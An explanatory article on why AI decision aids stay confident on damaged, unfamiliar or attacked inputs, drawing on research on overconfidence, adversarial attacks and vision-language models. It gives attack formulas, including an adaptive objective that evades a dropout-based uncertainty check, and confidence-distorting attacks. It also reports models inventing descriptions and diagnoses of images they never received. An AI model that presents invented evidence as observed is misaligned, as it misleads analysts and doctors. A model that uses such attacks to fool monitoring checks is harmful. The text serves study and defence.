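The theorem is that scaling almost any input up far enough drives the confidence in one class as close to 1 as you like. The exceptions are inputs in the rare directions where two classes tie for the steepest slope. The theorem also requires that no two classes have exactly the same weights within a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

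For example, if two classes have logits 2 and 0, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. If the constants are zero, scaling the input fivefold gives logits of 10 and 0 and a confidence of 99.995%, even though the scaled picture is the same pattern with larger numbers and contains no new evidence. The winning class also need not be a sensible one, because it is decided by the slopes in the outermost region, which may contain no training pictures.

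Some classifiers, such as radial basis function (RBF) networks, become less confident far from their training examples. In an RBF network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training example, and a bump's height falls with the distance $d$ from its centre as $e^{-\gamma d^2}$. Suppose a single launcher picture contributes 5 to the "launcher" logit at distance 0, the other class's logit stays at 0, and $\gamma$ is 1. Confidence in "launcher" is then 99.3% at the example itself, 86% at distance 1 and 52% at distance 2. Far from every training example, all the bumps are close to zero, so the logits are too, and the softmax outputs are nearly equal.

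The RBF network in Hein and colleagues' proof has the same training loss and softmax as the ReLU network, and it also has no "none of these" class. Of the three premises, only the growth of the logits fails for the RBF network, and its confidence far from the data is as low as it can be. Hein and colleagues left a similar guarantee for neural networks as an open problem.

Temperature scaling doesn't remove the effect, because it divides every logit by a fixed number. With $T = 5$, the logits 10 and 0 become 2 and 0, and confidence is back at 88%. Scaling the input by another factor of five returns confidence to 99.995%. Rejecting answers below a confidence threshold also fails, because inputs that are far enough out will pass any threshold below 1.

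The theorem relies on scaling an input without limit, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledged this and tested images of uniform random noise, multiplying each by the smallest factor that brought a network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the network. They then cut any values outside the permitted range back to its limits. The normally trained networks still gave at least 98.7% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%.

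High confidence on nonsense is therefore possible within the permitted range, but the images that produce it are unusual. At a factor of 8, about the median for the network that classifies ten kinds of animal and vehicle, roughly seven in eight values are at the maximum, so the picture looks like badly overexposed static. A saturated sensor might produce something similar. Fog and blur reduce contrast, and darkness multiplies pixel values by less than 1, whereas the theorem is about scaling them up. The theorem also covers only networks made of ReLU-type units and linear layers, which are piecewise linear. Vision transformers, which many current aids use, are not piecewise linear because their attention layers multiply features by one another.

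### Drift towards the best constant guess

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that confidence tends to fall as inputs get stranger. As inputs moved away from the training data, the outputs drifted towards a constant close to the best constant guess, which is the output that would minimise the training loss for a network that ignored its input. This suggests that growing logits are not the main influence on ordinary strange inputs, because they would make confidence rise.

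For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the best constant guess gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. If half of an aid's training pictures showed lorries, 30% buildings and 20% launchers, its outputs would drift towards 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. The changes included added noise and blur, sketches in place of photographs, skin images from patients in another country, and product reviews by new customers. They measured how strange each new dataset was by training a simple, separate classifier to tell it from the training data; the more easily the classifier could do so, the stranger the dataset. On average, stranger data gave outputs closer to the constant guess. The pattern held for image networks and a small text transformer, and across three loss functions.

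Kang and colleagues argue that training aligns each layer's weights with the features of the training pictures, which occupy only a small part of the space available to them. The features of a strange picture lie partly outside that part, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller numbers. This shrinkage compounds from layer to layer until little of the input's signal remains, and the output depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set the signal to zero at a late layer, the constants alone produced something close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. They also proved that a version of this shrinkage occurs in a simplified type of deep ReLU network.

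This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two papers consider inputs that differ from the training data in different ways. Hein and colleagues scale up one input without limit. Kang and colleagues test pictures with normal pixel values but strange content, and their proof assumes that inputs have a limited size. Damaged pictures from a real sensor are usually more like Kang and colleagues' test pictures.

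Confidence can stay high through much of this drift because the softmax saturates. Suppose that, in the aid with shares of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the features of a clear launcher picture add 10 to the "launcher" logit. The confidence is then 0.9998. If damage halves the features' contribution, the confidence is still 0.97, and the contribution has to shrink by 90% before the confidence falls to 0.40. So a network that is extremely confident on clean pictures can lose much of its signal with hardly any change in the confidence the user sees.

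The best constant guess can also be a confident one. If 95% of the training pictures showed an empty yard, a network that had drifted all the way to that guess would output "empty yard" with 95% confidence for a completely black frame. Many military and medical aids are built to detect rare things, so their training data may well be similarly unbalanced, unless the engineers balanced the classes.

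Some inputs don't cause the drift. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial examples produced larger features than normal pictures, and outputs further from the constant guess. They also trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces. Blurring the photographs moved the estimates towards the constant guess, as expected, but impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, moved them away from it and raised them. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

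### Accuracy and confidence on damaged images

Evidence that an aid's outputs shift on damaged or unfamiliar inputs doesn't show that its confidence falls as fast as its accuracy. An aid whose confidence drops from 95% to 80% is still dangerous if it is right only 30% of the time.

This table shows the average confidence scores of Hein and colleagues' normally trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. None of the networks had a correct class for the noise or the other pictures, so a sensible score would be 0.10 for the networks with 10 classes and 0.01 for the network with 100.

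| Training data | Own test pictures | Smoothed noise | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (10 classes) | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.49 (grey photographs of animals and vehicles) |
| House numbers (10 classes) | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.73 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles) |
| Animals and vehicles (10 classes) | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.80 (house numbers) |
| 100 kinds of object (100 classes) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.57 (house numbers) |

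Confidence fell in every case but stayed far too high. For the network trained on animals and vehicles, a confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of its own test pictures would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. These networks are small and old, so the results illustrate the pattern but don't measure how large the problem is today.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues made the best-known early comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty on shifted data, and found that the estimates got worse as the shift increased. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that both classification error and calibration error generally grew as inputs moved away from the training data. But calibration held up better under shift in vision transformers and a related design called MLP-Mixer than in older networks, and generally better in larger models than in smaller ones.

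*Beyond Overconfidence* extended the comparison to 2025, using the standard set of artificially damaged ImageNet photographs and real-world changes. As the shift grew more severe, the older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. Current models were typically underconfident on clean pictures and became well calibrated or slightly overconfident as the shift increased. One type, ConvNeXt, stayed underconfident throughout.

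This is consistent with the claim that confidence falls more slowly than accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on clean pictures with an average confidence of 0.72, and 50% accurate on damaged pictures with an average confidence of 0.51. It is better calibrated on the damaged pictures, yet its accuracy fell by 30 points and its confidence by only 21. Confidence falls less than accuracy in any model that goes from underconfident to well calibrated as its accuracy drops. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, the older and newer models both moved toward overconfidence, but the newer ones moved less and started from a safer level of confidence.

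The underconfidence on clean data works as a safety margin against overconfidence. Heavier damage can use up that margin, and temperature scaling fitted on clean images removes it.

The satellite encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested are also recent, but they did much worse under heavy cloud than the ImageNet results would suggest. Their calibration errors imply an average confidence of at least about 0.8 for the worst encoder, and near 0.5 for the best if its accuracy was close to the mean. So confidence fell sharply for some encoders and hardly changed for others under the same cloud.

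*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet kept that position on shifted versions of it. In the satellite results, however, clean accuracy only weakly predicted calibration under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.27). It did not even predict accuracy under simulated sensor noise, where the rank correlation was 0.05 at medium severity and −0.13 at the highest. A good result on photographs of everyday objects therefore may not carry over to another sensor, and a good result under motion blur, the mildest of the three kinds of damage, is little evidence of how a model will perform under noise.

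Darkness produced the most extreme gap in a study of two small vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) showed the models 100 photographs of food and asked which of four dishes was in each. Ferdous damaged the photographs in six ways, including compression, blur and glare, at three levels of severity. One model, Qwen2-VL-2B, was right on 99% of the clean photographs and on at least 87% under five of the six kinds of damage.

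The exception was severe underexposure, with brightness cut to 15% and noise added. Accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The model's stated confidence fell by only 0.03, to 0.87, and its average token probability by 0.06. The second model's accuracy dropped from 97% to 42%.

The token score was quite useful under mild and moderate damage. In most of those conditions, Qwen2-VL's score was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one more than 90% of the time. In severe darkness that figure was 62%, and with so few photographs Ferdous couldn't distinguish it from chance, which is 50%. Temperature scaling increased the calibration error in severe darkness from 0.65 to 0.76. Ferdous had fitted the temperature, 0.5, on clean photographs, where the model was slightly underconfident.

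This is a small study by one independent researcher, with artificial damage and models far less capable than today's best. The question format forced the models to choose an answer, so we can't tell whether they would otherwise have declined to answer. Part of the gap may also come from how the score is calculated. Ferdous averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Once a model has written "spring", "rolls" is almost certain to follow, so the average can stay high even if the choice of dish was a guess. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about its own scores, which mix confidence in the answer with the fluency of the text. It found that a larger model from the same family had a nearly constant score of about 0.999 on a standard set of picture questions, which is too little variation for the score to work as a warning.

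Larger models also stay confident when their inputs are mismatched. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, tested ten models that take video, sound and text together, including two versions of Google's Gemini. They started with video, sound and text that all presented the same thing, such as a barking dog, then replaced one, two or all three with material about something else. When all three were replaced, human annotators judged that the models should decline to answer in about 98% of cases, but the models' confidence stayed between roughly 60% and 100%. Asking the models to reason step by step made most of them better at declining when they should, but it also made them more overconfident.

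Across these studies, confidence falls more slowly than accuracy on average, but this isn't guaranteed in every case. The size of the gap depends on the model, the kind of damage and the model's initial confidence. In the face-photograph example, the damage pushed the output further from the cautious guess. A particular gap shouldn't be assumed for an aid without testing it on the damage its sensors are likely to suffer.

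### Why a few strong cues are enough

Average results don't explain why one damaged picture gets a low confidence score and another, equally damaged, gets a high one. The most useful idea comes from research on unfamiliar objects. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that the largest logit is a fairly good sign of whether a picture shows a known kind of object because it reflects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

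A trained network contains feature detectors, each responding to a pattern that helped separate the training classes. The logit for "launcher" is a weighted sum of their outputs. An unfamiliar object usually activates fewer detectors, so the largest logit is lower. No part of the network responds to unfamiliarity itself, because nothing in training favored developing a detector for patterns absent from the training data.

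As expected, Dietterich and Guyer found that pictures of unknown classes activated fewer features. In one small network, a picture of a known class activated about ten features above a set level, and a picture of an unknown class activated about six. To find out whether the missing features belonged to the object or the background, they took photographs with outlined objects, replaced each object with a heavily blurred copy, and noted which features weakened, since those had to depend on the object. They then examined 857 photographs of unfamiliar kinds of object. Weaker object features accounted for virtually all the variation in the pictures' unfamiliarity scores. In the picture with the lowest maximum logit, weak object features lowered that logit by 6.2 compared with the average for known objects, and all other features together lowered it by 1.3.

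They also tested two predictions. If the largest logit measures familiar features, it should detect unknown classes better than a method that measures the distance between a picture's features and those of the training data. It did, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.60 on one dataset. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad input as more suspicious than a random good one, and guessing gives 0.5.) Training on 80 additional classes should also help, because the network then has more features that can be missing from an unfamiliar picture. On another dataset, this raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89.

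The prediction that blurring a known object would make it look unknown also held. The AUROC for telling known from unknown objects was only 0.67 in that test, and it fell to 0.54 when the known objects were blurred. This is partly reassuring for users worried about damaged pictures, because the largest logit tends to fall when damage wipes out the whole object.

The trouble comes when damage leaves a few strong cues intact. Dietterich and Guyer studied unfamiliar classes and not damaged pictures, so this is an extension of their hypothesis, but it follows directly from how a logit adds up. Suppose an aid uses three features with these invented contributions:

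| Feature | "Launcher" | "Lorry" | "Building" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tube | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row of wheels | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Driver's cab | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

On a clear picture of a launcher, the logits are 6.5, 3.0 and 0, and the confidence in "launcher" is 0.97. If cloud hides the wheels and the cab, the logits become 4.0, 0 and 0, and the confidence is 0.96. The cloud has removed more than a third of the familiar evidence for "launcher", but the confidence barely changes because the cloud has also removed the evidence for "lorry". The answer is still right here, but a lorry carrying a long drainpipe under the same cloud would produce the same three logits and the same 0.96 for "launcher". If the cloud instead hides the tube of a real launcher, the aid's answer is "lorry", with a confidence of 0.60.

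The largest logit reflects the loss in this example, falling from 6.5 to 4.0, but the softmax discards that information. Discarding it seems to do little harm in practice, at least for unfamiliar objects. In Dietterich and Guyer's comparisons on five datasets, the softmax score's AUROC was never more than about 0.03 below the largest logit's. Both measures miss many of the same cases because they depend on the same feature detectors.

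The drainpipe is an example of the "familiarity trap" described in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024), in which networks confidently mistake new categories for similar known ones. So the strangest inputs are not necessarily the most dangerous. A picture that is wrong in one respect but otherwise familiar can get a higher confidence score than pure static, which may activate few features. The same mechanism might also explain what happened with the target-recognition program that Simpson described, if the overhead view hid most of the missile features the program had learned but preserved one or two strong cues.

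Dietterich and Guyer point out another case, in which an undamaged picture contains both a known object and an unknown one. The known object activates all its usual features, so the largest logit is high and the unknown object goes unnoticed. They suggest finding each object separately before scoring it. This helps only if the object detector also finds kinds of object that were absent from its training data.

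## Attacks that raise confidence in the wrong answer

In the drainpipe example, a lorry got a confident "launcher" label by bad luck. An attacker can cause such errors on purpose with an adversarial example, which often gets a higher confidence score than the unaltered picture.

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that barely visible changes to a picture could switch a neural network's label. In the best-known example, published a year later by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, a network recognised a photograph of a panda, then labelled an almost identical picture "gibbon" with more confidence than it had given "panda". The fooling images mentioned earlier come from a similar search that doesn't need to start from a picture of a real object.

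### How many tiny changes add up

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss on the correct class. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise that loss. With $x$ for the picture, $y$ for its true class, $\delta$ for the change and $L$ for the loss, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

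The budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any single value. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, so one brightness step is about 0.004.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, solves the problem roughly in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

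$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\bigr).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps and brings the picture back within the budget after each one.

A linear model shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose an aid has only two classes, and the gap between its "launcher" and "lorry" logits is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values. Let every weight have a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let the gap for a real launcher be 3.0, which gives a confidence of 95%. The attacker now moves every value by 0.005 in the direction that lowers the gap. Each move lowers it by only 0.00005, but together they lower it by

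$$150{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.005 = 7.5.$$

The gap falls from 3.0 to −4.5, and the aid answers "lorry" with 99% confidence, even though no pixel value has changed by much more than one brightness step.

Random noise of the same size would hardly matter, because its ups and downs mostly cancel. It would typically shift the gap by $0.01 \times 0.005 \times \sqrt{150{,}000}$, or about 0.02. The effect of the attack grows with the number of pixel values, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number. So an aid that stays accurate on noisy pictures may still be easy to attack.

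ReLU networks are linear within each region, as the previous section explained, even though deep networks are not linear overall. An attacker can therefore use the gradient to find the right direction for small enough changes to the input.

### Why the wrong answer gets such high confidence

Both classes have a softmax value of 50% at the point where the aid's answer switches from "launcher" to "lorry". An attacker who stopped just past that point would get "lorry" with low confidence, which a simple confidence threshold would catch. FGSM and PGD don't stop there because they try to maximise the loss, which is 0.69 at the switch and has no upper limit. They use the rest of their perturbation budget to widen the gap between the two classes.

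With more than two classes, the lost probability could in principle spread over all the wrong ones and leave the aid unsure. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows why one class usually gets most of it:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k \,\bigl(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\bigr).$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ is its current softmax value. If "lorry" has a softmax value of 0.30 and "building" has 0.01, the lorry term has thirty times the weight of the building term. The next step therefore mainly raises the "lorry" logit, which gives the lorry term more weight in the following step. A genuine picture usually contains evidence both for and against the right answer, whereas the attack changes every pixel value to favour the same answer.

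*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports that, on small image classifiers, low softmax confidence was worse than guessing at detecting PGD attacks. Its AUROC was 0.37 at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 0.02 at 8/255.

### Changing the confidence and keeping the answer

An attacker may achieve their goal without changing the answer, by distorting the confidence score or making the aid abstain on a good picture. In the linear example, suppose the aid refers any answer below 80% confidence to an analyst.

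| What the attacker wants | Change to each pixel value | Logit gap | Aid's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No attack) | 0 | 3.0 | "Launcher", 95% |
| Abstention on a good picture | 0.0011 | 1.3 | "Launcher", 79%, referred |
| A different answer | 0.0021 | −0.1 | "Lorry", 52%, referred |
| A different answer with high confidence | 0.0050 | −4.5 | "Lorry", 99% |

An attacker can make the aid abstain with about half the change needed to switch its answer. A small change can also raise the aid's confidence in a mistake it has already made. If the aid has mislabelled a lorry as "launcher" with a gap of 0.5 and a confidence of 62%, changing each pixel value by 0.002 raises that confidence to 97%.

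*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that distorts a model's confidence scores without changing its answers. The attack computes how each pixel value affects the confidence score, then alters the image to lower confidence when the model's answer is right and raise it when the answer is wrong. If an alteration would change the answer, the attack halves the alteration and tries again. Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy sees nothing unusual.

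To measure the harm, they sorted a model's answers by confidence and calculated the error rate among the most confident 1%, the most confident 2% and so on up to 100%, then averaged those error rates. A model whose mistakes have low confidence gets a low average. EfficientNetB0, a standard image network, was wrong on 22.3% of 50,000 test photographs and had an average of 0.069. With full access to the model and a budget of 0.005, the attack raised the average to 0.553. The worst possible order, with every wrong answer ranked above every right one, would give

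$$0.223 + 0.223 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.223} \approx 0.558.$$

Nearly all of the most confident 20% of the answers were wrong. The typical change to a pixel value was about 0.0026, less than one brightness step.

The attack also worked without access to the model's weights. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the changes on ten stand-in networks, all with the ResNet50 design, and used the target only to check its labels. At the same budget, the average error rose to 0.185 for EfficientNetB0 and to 0.437 for a ResNet50 target. An attacker who can guess an aid's design therefore has a large advantage.

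One practical obstacle is that the attacker has to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this but point out that some attackers won't care. Someone who wants to ruin a lender can raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower that of every "reject", regardless of which is correct. A military attacker could similarly raise the confidence of every "lorry" classification.

More elaborate confidence estimates failed too. SelectiveNet is a network trained to reject doubtful inputs. Under attack, the error rate among the answers that one version accepted rose from 0.7% to 8.3%. An ensemble of five networks did somewhat better than a single network, and larger ensembles resisted better than smaller ones. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) instead found ensembles the least robust of the methods it compared. The two studies used different attacks,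 and neither found a safe method.

An attacker can also try to keep the altered scores from looking odd. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes an attack from another team that gives each input a random confidence target. This does less harm than pushing every score as far as possible, but the attack is harder to notice because the spread of scores looks more natural.

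Attacks that force an aid to abstain have been studied less. The 2023 paper left attacks that raise uncertainty for future work. Galil and El-Yaniv lowered confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones, but their averages combine the two effects. Forced abstention still matters for any aid that refers doubtful cases to people, because each referral looks like sensible caution and enough of them would use up the analysts' time.

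### Dropout-based uncertainty in a landmine classifier

Some results with Monte Carlo dropout look more encouraging. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step of training. In Monte Carlo dropout, engineers leave it on when the network is in use, run the same picture through the network many times and treat the variation between runs as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. This is a substitute for training several networks and seeing whether they disagree, and it takes less computation.

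Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, applied MC dropout to a network that sorts pictures into grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, with 100 runs per picture. They used FGSM and PGD to attack a grenade picture that the network had classified correctly. The network mislabelled every attacked version, but its uncertainty also rose, from 0.22 for the clean picture to between 0.28 and 0.56 under FGSM, and to 2.45 and 5.61 under PGD at two attack strengths.

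These figures come from a single picture in a simulated dataset. Elsewhere in the study, a noisy picture that the network labelled correctly had an uncertainty of 0.84, higher than any of the FGSM values. A threshold low enough to catch the FGSM attacks would have rejected that correct answer too.

The value of 5.61 is also too large to be the variance of one class's softmax score, because the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. It was probably calculated from the logits. The network's dropout layer sits just before the final layer, so if an attack doubles the features at that point, the variance of the logits quadruples. The softmax score may still move closer to 1. Part of the rise in "uncertainty" under PGD may therefore reflect the same large logits that make a wrong answer look confident.

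Even a clean result on thousands of pictures would leave out the attacker who knows about the check. FGSM and PGD in their standard forms raise the loss and ignore the variance between dropout runs, so the rise that Lekhak and colleagues saw was a side effect. An adaptive attack would include the variance in its objective:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{Var}(x+\delta),$$

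where $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about looking normal. Each dropout run is an ordinary pass through the network, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the variance as well as that of the loss.

Galil and El-Yaniv damaged dropout-based uncertainty estimates using changes computed on stand-in networks with dropout switched off. The average error of a small image network still rose from 0.095 to 0.213, and running it thirty times per picture instead of ten made no real difference. However, their attack left the model's answers unchanged. An attacker who wants both a new wrong answer and low variance has to achieve them within the same limit on changes to the input. This is harder, but we can't tell from the landmine study how much harder. Lekhak and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not work against every attack.

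### Whether the attacks work in the field

All these experiments let the attacker set every pixel value directly. Someone who wants to hide a vehicle from a drone has to print or paint a pattern, and cannot choose the drone's height, its angle or the weather. The experiments may therefore seriously overstate the practical risk, a concern that RAND tested. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies.

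In a small digital experiment, an attacker with a complete copy of the model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the model's design nor its training data still cut it to 18%, so lack of knowledge about the target was not the main obstacle to an attack.

The RAND team designed patches with full knowledge of the three detection models, and digital versions reduced detection almost to zero. The team then attached printed versions to a Jeep and drove it through scrub and desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. The printed patches disrupted detection only at low altitude, and above about 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against surveillance from much farther away.

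They add that, at 30 frames per second, even a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would let the detector find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. But successive frames show almost the same scene, so a patch that works in one is likely to work in the next, and the real intervals between detections could be much longer.

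Cruder methods often did as well or better. Simulating metal corner reflectors on top of vehicles in radar images cut a detector's precision score from 57% to 32%, though retraining on such images brought it back to 56%. On voice recordings, an adversarial attack lowered the accuracy of speaker identification from 82% to 70%, while added static lowered it to 56% and a reduced sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The audio comparison is a little unfair because the adversarial attack was designed to target transcription, not speaker identification. Zhang and colleagues note that newer audio attacks work through the air, at least in quiet laboratories.

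Researchers have tested attacks on commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one car's recognition system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published attacks on four recent car models from top-selling brands. The attacks used stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the cars. The team designed them on public recognition models, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two hid the stop sign from one car every time. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on recognition models the attacks weren't designed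 on.

Wang and colleagues suspect that memory explains much of the difference. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, even if the team showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten independent moments and the attack has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, it hides the sign only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the time. A fake sign has to be detected only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment would get it through $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of the time.

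Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. Differences between the cars' models and the public models used to design the stickers may matter more. The tests also took place in easy conditions, on sunny afternoons at 5 mph.

So the objection is strong for attempts to hide a moving object from a distant or changing viewpoint, but weaker for attempts to create a false detection, which memory makes easier and which RAND did not study. RAND also excluded digital attacks, reasoning that an enemy inside the network could do worse than alter pixels. But if an aid accepts commercial or open-source images, outsiders can choose the pixel values without breaking into the network. Both studies recorded whether a system found an object but did not measure confidence, so the systems' confidence in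 their wrong answers in the field remains unknown.

### The gains and costs of robust training

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked pictures. At each step an attack looks for the worst change within the budget, and training then adjusts the weights $w$ to lower the loss on the result:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(f_w(x+\delta),\, y)\Bigr].$$

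This training takes more computing time. If the inner attack takes ten steps, each training step needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. The training also makes the network less accurate on clean pictures, and an invented example shows why.

Suppose 10,000 pixel values are each 0.004 above average in pictures of launchers and 0.004 below it in pictures of lorries, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. One pixel is almost no help in telling the two apart, but the sum of all 10,000 deviations from average has a mean of 40 for launchers and a standard deviation of 10, so a model that classifies by the sign of the sum is right 99.997% of the time. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.005 can shift the sum by 50, which lowers the mean for launchers to −10 and the model's accuracy to 16%.

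If the pictures also contain one strong cue, 0.2 above or below average with the same noise, a model that relies on it alone is right 97.7% of the time, and 97.4% under attack. Adversarial training favours this second model, because any cue smaller than the budget does more harm than good once an attacker can reverse it. The second model is much more accurate than the first under attack, but it gets 2.3% of clean pictures wrong, when the error rate could have been almost zero.

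The protection also applies only to the kind of change used in training. A patch changes a few pixels a lot, so a network trained against tiny changes across the whole image may have no defence against it. RAND's radar detector recovered almost completely because the engineers knew exactly which reflectors to train on.

Other defences also have drawbacks. When the RAND team scrambled the pixels of every picture before its model processed them, attacks became much less effective, but the model's accuracy dropped by 20%. Keeping spare models in case an enemy steals the one in use meant dividing the training data between them. Under the same attack, each of three such models was right on only 10% to 12% of pictures, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

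Attacks can still distort a model's confidence scores even when its answers are robust. Galil and El-Yaniv tested their attack on an adversarially trained network and concluded that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection. A vendor's robustness figure therefore needs to come with the size and type of input change it covers, and with a separate test of whether the confidence score still ranks right answers above wrong ones under attack.

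## Answers given when the evidence is missing

A decision aid sometimes receives a question about a picture without the picture itself, because an upload failed or a program dropped the attachment. For example, an analyst might ask how many launchers are in a satellite picture that failed to attach. The aid should report that there is no picture, but vision-language models often describe one anyway.

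### Questions without their images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "mirage" for a description of an image the model never received, given without any sign of doubt. The team, mostly at Stanford, wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories that included chest X-rays, licence plates, circuit diagrams and satellite views. They sent the questions without the images and didn't mention that anything was missing. A response counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

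Leading models of late 2025 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produced mirages, or descriptions of images they had not been given, more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro invented a Texas registration when asked for the number on a licence plate. When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with correct textbook details for that tissue. Gemini 3 Pro also estimated that a non-existent crowd contained exactly 98 people.

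The wording around the question greatly affected how often models produced mirages. When the team added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' own chat products than through the API, the interface that other software uses, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message raised the rate in the chat products to a similar level. This is a risk for decision aids, because the software around a model may add such a line automatically even if the attachment never arrives.

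In a mirage, the model makes up the whole picture, rather than inventing a detail about a real one. If a real picture shows one launcher and the aid reports two, anyone who compares the report with the picture can find the mistake. A report based on a mirage can be coherent and even correct. The aid may report one launcher in a yard that does contain one, but it would have given the same report if the yard had been empty.

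Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, use the term more broadly, for answers that treat a blank or unrelated image as the one the question is about. This includes cases where a hospital system attaches another patient's X-ray. They point out that whoever checks the report, if anyone does, usually hasn't seen the model's input. A failed upload is obvious to someone looking at the empty image window, but not to a doctor who reads only the text or to a program that passes it on.

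Asadi and colleagues also examined which illnesses a model invents. They told Gemini 3 Pro that a message had one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. Diagnoses of disease clearly outnumbered normal findings. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were among the most common. The test used one model and a prompt that asked for a diagnosis, so other models may give different results. In another of their examples, GPT-5 found no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray that didn't exist. That may be the more dangerous error, since a doctor will usually follow up an alarming result but may send a patient home after a normal one.

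### High test scores without the images

The team then removed the images from six standard tests and gave the questions to four models. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images, with medical tests at the upper end.

Guessing explains part of the accuracy that remains without images. One of the tests has 2,000 expert medical questions with five options each, so random guessing would score about 20%. GPT-5.1 got 65.5% right with the images and 43.9% without them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. If we subtract the 20 points for guessing from both scores, it kept 52%. The questions may also contain real evidence, such as a patient's symptoms, that would also help a doctor who hadn't seen the image.

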